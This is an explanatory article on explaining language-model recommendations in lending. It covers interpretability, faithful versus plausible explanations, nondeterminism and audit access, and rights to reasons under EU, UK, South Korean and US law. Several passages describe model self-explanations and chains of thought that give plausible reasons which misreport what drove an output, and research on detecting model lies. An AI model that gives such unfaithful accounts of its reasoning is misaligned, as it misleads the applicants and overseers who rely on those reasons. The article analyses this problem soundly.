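# Explaining the outputs of language models: technical and legal requirements

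## What explaining a model's output can mean

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Organisations use language models to summarise files, sort applications and recommend decisions about people. An organisation that acts on a recommendation may later have to explain it. People mean different things by "explain", and an explanation that satisfies an engineer can be useless to the person the decision went against.

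In an invented example, a woman asks a lender for a loan worth eight months of her take-home pay, to be repaid over three years. The lender sends her application form, her bank statements and a note from her landlord to a hosted model, meaning one that runs on the computers of its provider, the company that developed it. The lender can see the model's inputs and outputs but not the computation between them. The model returns a recommendation to refuse the loan and a short memo with a single reason, that her income is too low for the loan. The landlord's note mentions two late rent payments, but the memo does not. The lender refuses the loan, and she asks why.

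The set-up is realistic. According to figures cited in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), 38% of mortgage lenders had adopted AI of any kind in 2024, and 63% of those adopters relied on outside products for work such as document classification, underwriting and risk scoring. Lenders that want a language model will mostly rent one, because financial firms generally lack the money and computing power to develop their own (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025, *Managing explanations*).

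### Three questions inside "why?"

An engineer at the lender would want to know what in the computation produced the word "refuse". It could have been the income figure, the late rent, or something nobody intended, such as the order in which the lender's software attached the documents. Interpretability research tries to answer this from the model's internal computation. A good answer identifies what actually influenced the output and lets the engineer predict what the model will do when that factor changes. It does not have to be fair, short, or understandable to the applicant.

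The applicant wants reasons, as would her lawyer or a court. In many places the law entitles her to a statement of reasons, an account of the decision that she can understand and contest. A good statement is true and specific to her, and it gives her something to dispute, such as a payslip the lender misread, or something to put right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, borrows from the philosophy of science the distinction between how someone arrived at a result and what justifies it. He argues that formulas and weights don't help borrowers understand their own situation, so a right to explanation has to include a legal justification as well as a technical account. The loan case suggests why both are needed. If the late rent tipped the recommendation, a letter about low income might justify a refusal under the lender's policy and still misinform her about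 what happened.

An explanation can give a true reason for a decision without telling the applicant enough to change the outcome. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives an example from US public housing, where a family has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact bars admission on its own. A language model given the rules and the application explained the refusal by the assets alone. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home. Arunkumar scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models on whether changing the facts they cited could reverse the decision. Where several reasons applied, explanations from the strongest models passed this test in 92 to 99% of cases, and those from the weakest in 23%. Those decisions came from written rules, so Arunkumar could compute which changes would have sufficed.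 The lender has no such list, but if low income and late rent would each have led to a refusal, an applicant whose letter names only income could earn more and still be refused for late rent.

A financial supervisor, an auditor or the lender's own board wants to know whether the lender decided properly. A good answer for them consists of records and test results showing which version of the model ran, what documents it received, how the lender tested it beforehand, who could overrule it, and whether similar applicants get similar treatment. For complex models that nobody can fully explain, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest compensating safeguards, including frequent repeat testing, human oversight and automatic "circuit breakers" that halt the model in extreme conditions. A lender could have all of this and still not know which fact led the model to recommend against an applicant.

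Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it did so, and they note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reverses the two definitions. A contract or supplier questionnaire that uses either term should therefore define it.

The law doesn't require an explanation for most of what language models write. If the lender's staff use the same model to draft an email about a meeting, nobody has a right to an explanation of the wording. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds no general right to explanation in the United States, only duties to explain particular decisions about people, such as refusals of credit. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which Górski reproduces, likewise covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

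### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The lender's instructions and the applicant's documents become one long sequence of tokens. The model uses that sequence to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats the process with the longer sequence. This produces both the recommendation and the memo. Many recent models first use the same procedure to write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that precedes the final answer.

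Suppose that at the point where the model gives its recommendation, it assigns "refuse" a probability of 0.7 and "approve" 0.3. Then about three in ten runs on the same file would end in approval.

An operator can remove the random draw by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software pick the most probable token every time, but runs can still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes 1,000 identical requests for text about Richard Feynman, all at temperature zero, that produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

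The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A busy server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes that order. Other customers' traffic can therefore slightly change the probabilities in the applicant's case, which is enough to change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. Once the company's engineers kept the order of the additions constant, all 1,000 texts came out the same. The fix slows the model down. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. A lender using a hosted model cannot make this change because the servers belong to the provider.

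Outputs can differ in wording without giving different decisions, and both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. But this kind of variation matters to a lender. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), which tested models on financial tasks, gives the example of a bank that must show regulators that identical customers get identical credit decisions. In those tests, two small models were 100% consistent at temperature zero, but the much larger GPT-OSS-120B was only 12.5% consistent.

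With some older credit-scoring methods, an analyst can open the model and find the rule it applied. A decision tree, for example, is a set of if-then branches, and anyone can follow an application through them to the point where it failed. Nobody writes a language model's instructions by hand, so it contains no line such as "refuse after two late payments". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how training adjusts the strengths of the connections between layers of simple processing units whenever the model makes mistakes. The finished model consists of these strengths, called weights. There are billions of them, and the weights used to process the applicant's rent are also used for recipes and poetry.

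Researchers can recover parts of the computation behind a model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the resulting explanations are often incomplete and that most current methods for tracing a computation explain one specific token at a time rather than a whole memo. It considers these limitations open challenges, not fundamental barriers.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

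The memo about the applicant's income sounds right because lenders often refuse people for low income, but income may not have influenced this recommendation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the standard terms for this distinction. An explanation is plausible if it convinces its reader and faithful if it identifies what actually influenced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to be possibly the worst case, and their example is a judge who relies on one when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

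Readers cannot tell whether an explanation matches a model's workings just by reading it closely. They would already have to understand the model, and then they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people do their jobs without matching the model's workings. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error, even though the highlights would never reflect what the model did.

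The memo is a self-explanation, the model's own statement of why it answered as it did, and should be treated with particular suspicion. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. A chain of thought is not more trustworthy by default. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that it can set out a valid route to the answer without being the computation the model performed. So a loan officer who signs the memo because it seems sensible has checked only that it is plausible.

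*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a workable standard for judging whether an explanation is faithful. Someone who has seen a faithful explanation should be better at predicting the model's answers to similar inputs than someone who has not. Someone who believes the memo would predict that the refusal would stand if the two late payments were removed from the landlord's note, but would be reversed if her income were much higher. The lender can check both predictions by running the model again with one fact in the input changed. This is a counterfactual test, and it does not require examining the model's internals.

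The result will seldom be a clear yes or no, because an explanation simplifies and so always loses something. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. In this case, income might have had most of the influence and the late rent a little. An engineer could accept a memo that left out the late rent. It is harder to say whether the applicant should have to accept it, since a small influence can still decide a close case.

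### One refusal or the whole system

An explanation can concern one applicant's refusal or the model's behaviour over all applications. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call these local and global explanations. They expect customers to want local explanations, and developers, validators and regulators to care more about global ones. Neither kind can replace the other. Finding that income was the most important factor across ten thousand applications, for example, would not establish that it decided this applicant's case.

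Some patterns in a model's decisions are visible only across many cases. Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 US mortgage applications that lenders had refused and gave each one to four language models twice. The applicant's finances stayed the same, and only two fields about the neighbourhood changed: its relative income, which they matched closely, and its share of minority residents. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 54.7% of New York applications in Hispanic-majority neighbourhoods and 34.0% of the same applications in matched White-majority ones. Another, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in its decisions, but when it refused both versions, it tended to list more reasons against the one from the minority neighbourhood. This difference was significant in 12 of the 15 combinations of state and ethnic group. An applicant could not have noticed it from her own list of reasons. These were small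 models, and the prompt explicitly included the minority share, so the size of the gaps is a poor guide to what a current hosted model would do at a real lender. The method still applies to such models, and it needs only their inputs and outputs.

### How much of the model the lender can see

Evaluators usually describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box, the scheme that *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out. For a lender, the practical levels of access are text only, text with token probabilities, and open weights.

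A lender that sees only the model's text output has to estimate the probability of "refuse" by running the same file many times. If the true probability is 0.7, the estimate after a hundred runs would still be uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

Some providers also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, so the 0.7 can be read from a single run. If the model writes a chain of thought first, that probability applies only to the chain generated in that run. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) obtained usable probabilities from two GPT models, but the other closed services it tested either rejected the request or returned nothing usable.

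Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a lender that runs one can examine its internal activity and keep the exact version it used. If the lender used a hosted model instead, it cannot later explain the recommendation by running the applicant's file through an open-weight model, because that would explain only the open-weight model's recommendation.

More access to a model does not always give a better answer about it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to audit other models at each level of access. When they estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, more queries helped considerably but access to the internals hardly helped, because the gap depends only on the outputs. Internal access was more useful for detecting whether a language model's reply was a lie. On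 a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a detector given 100 transcripts and one internal layer scored 0.92, while one given 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers scored 0.90. Even with full access and the most data, however, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that the detector had not met in training.

The split between those tasks is a useful guide to explaining a loan refusal, although none of them involves one. The lender can use text alone to investigate whether the late rent changed the recommendation, because that is a question about outputs. Checking whether the memo misreports what happened inside the model is closer to lie detection, which is difficult for a lender using a hosted model.

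## Rights to an explanation in EU, UK and South Korean law

If the lender operates in the European Union, it must first establish whether software alone made the decision. If so, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives the applicant a right to an explanation. If a person really made the decision, she may still have rights under the AI Act or consumer credit law. In each case, the lender is responsible for answering her. It is the controller under the GDPR (the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used) and the deployer under the AI Act (the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work). It cannot meet either duty by referring her to the company that built the model.

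### Decisions that software takes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from judging people's behaviour by automated processing alone.

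Most arguments are about the word "solely". European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider all the relevant data. A refusal probably still counts as solely automated if the lender's loan officer reads the memo, finds it sensible and signs, but probably not if she opens the bank statements and the landlord's note, forms her own view and sometimes overrules the model. Figures on how often officers overrule the model would be useful evidence. Fines can be large, and Rijo links Article 22 decisions to an €825 million fine on Uber.

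A company can fall under Article 22 even if another company makes the final decision. In SCHUFA (C-634/21), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 7 December 2023, a German credit agency had scored a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman might have been unable to get an explanation, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency would not have had to explain it because it had not refused the loan.

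That ruling concerned a score from a separate company, but its reasoning could extend to a recommendation the lender generates itself. If a recommendation to refuse leads to refusal in nearly every case, the decision may still fall under Article 22 even though the officer signs it. The ruling is less likely to make the model's provider responsible as it did the credit agency, SCHUFA. SCHUFA collected data about people and chose how to score them, whereas a provider that only runs the lender's prompts normally acts on the lender's instructions.

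Article 22 allows a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on data about health, ethnicity and other sensitive matters. Bank statements can easily contain such data, for instance in a payment to a clinic.

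The duty to explain comes from Articles 13 to 15. Articles 13 and 14 require a controller that takes such decisions to disclose that it does so, provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences. It must do this when it collects data from the person, or soon after it obtains the data from elsewhere. Article 15 entitles the person to ask for the same information later, and the controller normally has a month to reply. The applicant would use Article 15, because she can invoke it after the refusal.

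### The dispute over a right to explanation

Lawyers disagreed for years over whether these articles gave anyone a right to an explanation of a particular decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that they did not. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of a decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble, and recitals help courts interpret a regulation but create no rights. Article 22 lists the safeguards that people must have, and explanation is not among them. Articles 13 and 14 apply before any decision exists, so they can only require a general description of the system, and Article 15 uses the same words. On this view, the applicant could learn that the lender's system considers income and rent history, but not why it recommended refusing her.

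Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it and helps her use her rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that describing a system was separate from explaining a decision. If a system always treats the same data in the same way, anyone who knows how it works and what data it received can work out why it produced a particular result.

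Selbst and Powles's second argument applies better to a traditional credit scorecard than to a language model. Even if the provider published all of its model's weights, the applicant would still not know why the lender refused her. Selbst and Powles's argument about what "meaningful" means does not depend on the technology, and the Court of Justice later reasoned in much the same way.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

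The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile operator had refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that because of trade secrecy it did not have to disclose more than it already had, but it lost in October 2019. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but had not explained how this produced the score. The score was also puzzling, because it suggested that her credit standing was very good. The City of Vienna, which was responsible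 for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless decided that the agency had done enough, so CK took the matter back to court.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the agency should disclose: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value that CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores that the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

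The Court found in Article 15 a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated mechanism worked and the result it produced. The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The judges reasoned that the right is meant to let people challenge a decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. They also relied on recital 71, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had considered too weak to create a right. Their point that Article 22 is narrow still holds, because the Court was interpreting the duty that accompanies solely automated decisions.

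The Court did not adopt the expert's list. The controller has to describe what it did so that the person can understand which of her data it used, and the complexity of the operations does not excuse it from this duty. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. That was guidance to one court about one kind of profiling, so a lender should not assume that such an explanation will always be enough.

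The Court also addressed the mismatch between CK's good score and the operator's refusal. If the agency had given the operator a different, worse result, CK could ask for that credit profile, and the agency would have to explain how it had produced the profile. She could check the underlying facts through her separate right to see her own data. By the same reasoning, the loan applicant could probably obtain both the model's memo about her and the documents the lender gave the model.

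A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data cannot simply refuse to give it. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR ruled this out, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a country cannot decide the outcome in advance. If the secret belongs to the provider of a hosted model, the authority can still demand it, since the GDPR gives authorities that power over companies that process data on a controller's behalf.

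An Austrian court applied the judgment within months. According to Rijo, on 28 May 2025 the court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that met the new standard.

### What "actually applied" can mean for a language model

A credit agency that uses a scoring rule can disclose the rule, but it is less clear what the lender should disclose. It could send the applicant the instructions it wrote for the model, such as to compare her income with the size of the loan. But those are the principles the lender wanted the model to apply, and the model may not have followed them. The lender could instead send the memo, but that may leave out the late rent.

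The word "actually" seems to exclude both answers unless the lender has evidence that they match what happened. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" is a close parallel, because it sounded like a description of a method but did not explain the assessment that led to CK being refused a contract. An explanation under Article 15 therefore has to be faithful and not just plausible.

More technical detail would not solve the problem, because the Court rejected both formulas and lists of steps as explanations. A copy of the model's weights would be a very long formula, and a trace of its internal activity would be a list of steps. For a lender using a hosted model, the most defensible explanation would state which documents the model received, what the lender asked it to do with them, who reviewed the recommendation, and which facts would have changed that recommendation. The lender can investigate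 the last point with counterfactual tests.

Even this answer is harder to give with a language model than with a scorecard. The applicant is entitled to understand which of her data the lender used. The model processed every word of the landlord's note, so the lender must at least tell her that the model received it. But a list of everything in the file would be accurate and nearly useless, because it would not show whether the late rent mattered more than her postcode.

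Randomness is harder to deal with, because the Court's suggestion about different data works best when the same data always lead to the same result. If the model would approve her unchanged file in three out of ten runs, an approval after the lender removes the late rent payments might be due to chance. The lender would have to compare many runs with and without the late payments and, if it found that they made a refusal more likely, tell her so. It should probably also tell her that the same application could have succeeded on another run, since an honest account of the procedure "actually applied" could hardly omit this.

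The Court did not consider a controller that has no access to the workings of its own system. Still, since a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from explaining its decisions, the lender would struggle to argue that renting the model does. SCHUFA supports this view, because the Court there rejected an interpretation that could have left people unable to get an explanation from either company.

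### Decisions with a person in the loop

If the loan officer really makes the decision, the applicant can still ask to see her data, but Article 22 no longer applies, so she does not have the right that CK won. Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, on the European Commission's help site, reproduces the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

The article covers a decision that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of an AI system. The word "solely" does not appear, so the article can apply even when a human makes the decision. It is less clear how much the output must influence the decision. An officer who reads the memo only after making up her mind has arguably not decided on the basis of it, though the lender would need good records to make that argument convincing.

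The system must also be a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, excluding the annex's second category, critical infrastructure. The annex lists systems by use, including assessing creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. It does not list general-purpose language models, but a lender that uses one to assess borrowers is putting it to a listed use and may take on a provider's duties by doing so. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but not if they profile people. A lender that claims its model only summarises files would have trouble relying on this exemption if the summaries evaluate applicants' finances.

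The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The words "they consider" make the second condition depend partly on her own view. The lender cannot sensibly demand proof of discrimination before it explains its decision, since she may need the explanation to find out whether it discriminated.

If these conditions hold, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the GDPR duty, Article 86 does not mention the logic of the system, so the lender might satisfy it without explaining how the model reached its recommendation. But the main elements of the decision include the officer's own reasons, which a description of the software would omit. A reasonable explanation would include the documents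 the model read (her form, bank statements and landlord's note), its recommendation to refuse, what the officer then checked, and the facts on which the officer based the decision. If the officer simply adopted the model's reasons, the lender would again have to establish whether those reasons are faithful.

EU or national law can make exceptions to Article 86 for particular systems, and the right applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. The GDPR will usually cover the same ground for solely automated decisions. Loans also fall under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, the directive entitles her to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. She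 can also give her view and ask for a review. Because the assessment need only involve automated processing, this threshold is much lower than the GDPR's requirement that a decision be solely automated. Article 86 may therefore add little for loans. It matters more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after reading an AI system's ranking, because she has no equivalent of the credit directive.

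### Whether Article 86 applies before December 2027

The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments the EU published on 24 July, delayed parts of it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will not apply to the uses in Annex III until 2 December 2027. These sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the AI Act Service Desk shows no amendment to it.

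An applicant could argue that her right to an explanation under Article 86 has existed since August 2026, because the legislators specified what they were postponing and did not include that article. The reasons for the delay give her argument some support. The Future of Privacy Forum attributes the delay largely to late technical standards and missing guidance, and the lender does not need a technical standard to tell her what part a model played in the decision to refuse her.

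The lender would reply that no credit-scoring system is legally "high-risk" yet, because Article 6, which gives the uses in Annex III that status, is in the part of Chapter III postponed until December 2027. On this reading, Article 86 covers no systems until then. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III for the systems it covers, and that the annex is already part of the Act.

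The lender's argument seems somewhat stronger, because the annex lists the uses but Article 6 is the provision that classifies systems as high-risk. It would also be odd if deployers owed explanations more than a year before providers had to give them the documentation they need to explain decisions. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them is also postponed, so many people would not know they had a reason to ask for an explanation. But the text supports both readings, and the Service Desk's summary of the article does not resolve the question.

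In its original wording, Article 111 of the Act exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use when the high-risk rules took effect, unless the design later changes significantly. If the exemption extends to Article 86, a lender with a long-established system might not have to give explanations under that article even after December 2027. It is unclear how the exemption would apply to a hosted model, because the provider may replace the model several times a year, and the lender might have to argue that each new version was not a significant change.

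In at least one case, Yettel Bulgaria (C-806/24), a Bulgarian court has asked the Court of Justice about Article 86. The dispute concerns phone charges that an operator calculated automatically. An organisation that intends to rely on either reading should check the status of that case, although it may not resolve the question of timing. Phone billing does not clearly fall under any use in Annex III, and the dispute began well before August 2026, so the Court could dispose of the reference without interpreting the article in detail.

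The uncertainty should make little difference to the lender, because the credit directive already requires it to be able to explain its assessment. An explanation that meets that duty will contain most of what Article 86 requires. An employer has more to gain from waiting, but it would be taking a risk on an unsettled point of law to avoid writing a fairly short letter.

### The proposed rewriting of Article 22

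The GDPR's test may also change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other data laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The package would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement of when organisations may make them. The three permitted situations would remain, but a decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

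That clause matters to lenders because a loan officer can always decide an application. On a strict reading, automation is therefore never necessary for a loan, and the lender has to rely on consent or on a specific law. The Commission's wording would remove that obstacle but keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

Governments in the Council of the EU, which must agree the law with the European Parliament, have changed their position on this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council compromise because it appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council's later draft of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), appears to combine the two approaches. It restores the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions but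 keeps the clause that lets a lender automate a decision a human could make.

EU ambassadors agreed the Council's position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a failed attempt. The text, document 14756/26, is 179 pages long (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Public discussion has focused on cookies and the use of personal data to train AI. The text is four months newer than the June draft, and the June compromise may not have survived, so anyone planning around Article 22 should check the new wording.

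The package could also affect how people obtain an explanation. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that the Council wants to make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests. The Commission had proposed letting controllers refuse people who abuse the right of access for purposes "other than the protection of their data". A lender might cite that wording to refuse a loan applicant who wants an explanation in order to sue. The June draft appears to require evidence of an abusive intention instead, and gives the example of someone who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. That version should protect an applicant who only wants to contest the lender's decision.

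None of this is law, and Article 22 and the judgment in CK's case apply unchanged until Parliament and the Council agree. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. As Rijo explains, organisations may now make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data. A UK lender still needs a lawful basis for using the applicant's data, but no longer has to show that automation was necessary for the contract.

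The new articles apply to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". When an organisation judges whether human involvement was meaningful, it must consider how far profiling produced the outcome. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. The organisation must give the person affected information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they want it, and let them contest the outcome.

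The list of safeguards does not include the word "explanation", but the applicant can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, because the UK version of Article 15 retains that right. It is less certain how much she would get. SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria were both decided after the UK left the EU, so British courts may take them into account but need not follow them. A lender operating in both places would be sensible to write one explanation to the EU standard. The UK has no equivalent of Article 86, so decisions with real human involvement are largely outside these rules.

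### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, states as a general principle that people affected by AI should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind a result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. Article 34 turns this into a duty for businesses that supply "high-impact" AI, a category that includes loan screening and hiring. They must have a plan for explaining, as far as is technically feasible, the final result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data.

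The practical difference between this and the European position that complexity is no excuse may be smaller than it looks. Even a company that rents its model can run counterfactual tests, so it would be hard for it to claim that no explanation was feasible. The limit protects such a company more when the explanation concerns training data, because the company knows only what the provider has published.

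The lender might not owe this duty at all, because the Act distinguishes businesses that develop AI or offer products and services built on it from those that merely use them. A lender that rents a screening system for its own staff might count as a user, in which case the duty would fall on the supplier. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

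Two older laws give Koreans firmer rights. Since 15 March 2024, the Personal Information Protection Act has let people demand an explanation of a fully automated decision about them, and refuse such a decision if it seriously affects their rights or duties, with some exceptions. The Credit Information Act gives them a separate right to an explanation of automated credit evaluations. A Korean loan applicant would probably start with the credit law, because it gives her a right she can invoke herself.

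### The duties side by side

| Law | What triggers the duty | What the person can get | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which another firm "draws strongly" | A concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied; usually also human intervention and a chance to contest | Since 25 May 2018; the Court of Justice clarified the content on 27 February 2025 |
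| EU Consumer Credit Directive, through national law | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks; a chance to comment and ask for a review | From 20 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, even if a human decides; only where other EU law does not already give the right | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027, depending on the reading |
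| UK GDPR, Articles 15 and 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision and the logic involved; human intervention and a chance to contest | New rules since 5 February 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 34 | High-impact AI, including loan screening and hiring; the duty falls on AI businesses | The result, the main criteria and an outline of the training data, as far as technically feasible | Since 22 January 2026 |
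| South Korea, Personal Information Protection Act | A fully automated decision about a person | An explanation; a right to refuse if the effect is serious | Since 15 March 2024 |

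## Duties to state reasons in United States law

In the United States, a credit applicant's main right to an explanation comes from credit law. Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976 to require lenders to state their specific reasons when they refuse credit. The duty is the same whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a language model made the decision, so the European argument about "solely" automated decisions hardly arises.

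### The adverse action notice

US lenders must send an adverse action notice when they refuse credit or worsen its terms. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, gives them 30 days from receiving a completed application to send it. The lender can state its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. The lender cannot simply write that she fell short of its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

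Regulation B sets no maximum number of reasons, but its official commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help an applicant, and lenders usually give no more than four. They may not omit a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of a car counted heavily against an applicant, the lender has to name it, even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. A notice can lawfully give "length of residence" as a reason without indicating how long she should have lived there, so it may give her little to act on.

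Under the commentary, the reasons a lender gives must reflect how the decision was made. If a scoring system made it, the reasons must be factors that the system scored. One accepted method is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and pick the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. If a person used her own judgement, the reasons must be things in the file that she actually reviewed. A language model does not fit either case well. It awards no points for income or rent, so the lender has nothing to compare. A loan officer who reviewed the file and made her own decision can give her own reasons, but one who simply adopted the model's recommendation can take reasons only from the memo.

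Regulation B includes a sample notice with a checklist of common reasons. One is "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", which is almost exactly the reason in the memo, so the lender's staff could tick only that box. That notice would break the law if the late rent was a principal reason for the refusal. The form has no box for late rent. The nearest one concerns overdue credit obligations, but under the commentary, lenders should not check the closest factor when it isn't the one they used. The lender would have to use the line marked "Other" and write that the applicant's landlord had reported two late payments.

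The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds duties when the damaging information came from outside the lender. If a refusal rests even partly on a credit report, the lender must name the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. It must also give her any credit score it used and the key factors behind the score, normally no more than four. The file contains no credit report, but another part of the FCRA covers information from other third parties. If the landlord sent the note directly to the lender and it contributed to the refusal, the lender must tell the applicant that she can ask in writing what kind of information it was. A lender that trusted the memo would not know it had to tell her this.

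### Lenders that do not know why their model refused

In Circular 2022-03, of May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, concluded that a lender may not use an algorithm that is too complex for the lender to identify the reasons for refusing credit. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. A footnote discusses techniques that estimate a model's reasons after a decision. The CFPB expected lenders to validate those estimates, and warned that this might be impossible with less interpretable models. The memo is a weaker basis for stating reasons than such an estimate, because nobody derived it from the model's behaviour.

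Circular 2023-03, issued in September 2023, dealt with the sample form, and one of its examples closely resembles the loan case. If an algorithm refuses an applicant because of her profession, a notice citing insufficient income would probably be unlawful. The CFPB also asked for more detail than lenders were used to giving. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of how she spends would probably have to describe the spending it objected to, since "purchasing history" would be too vague.

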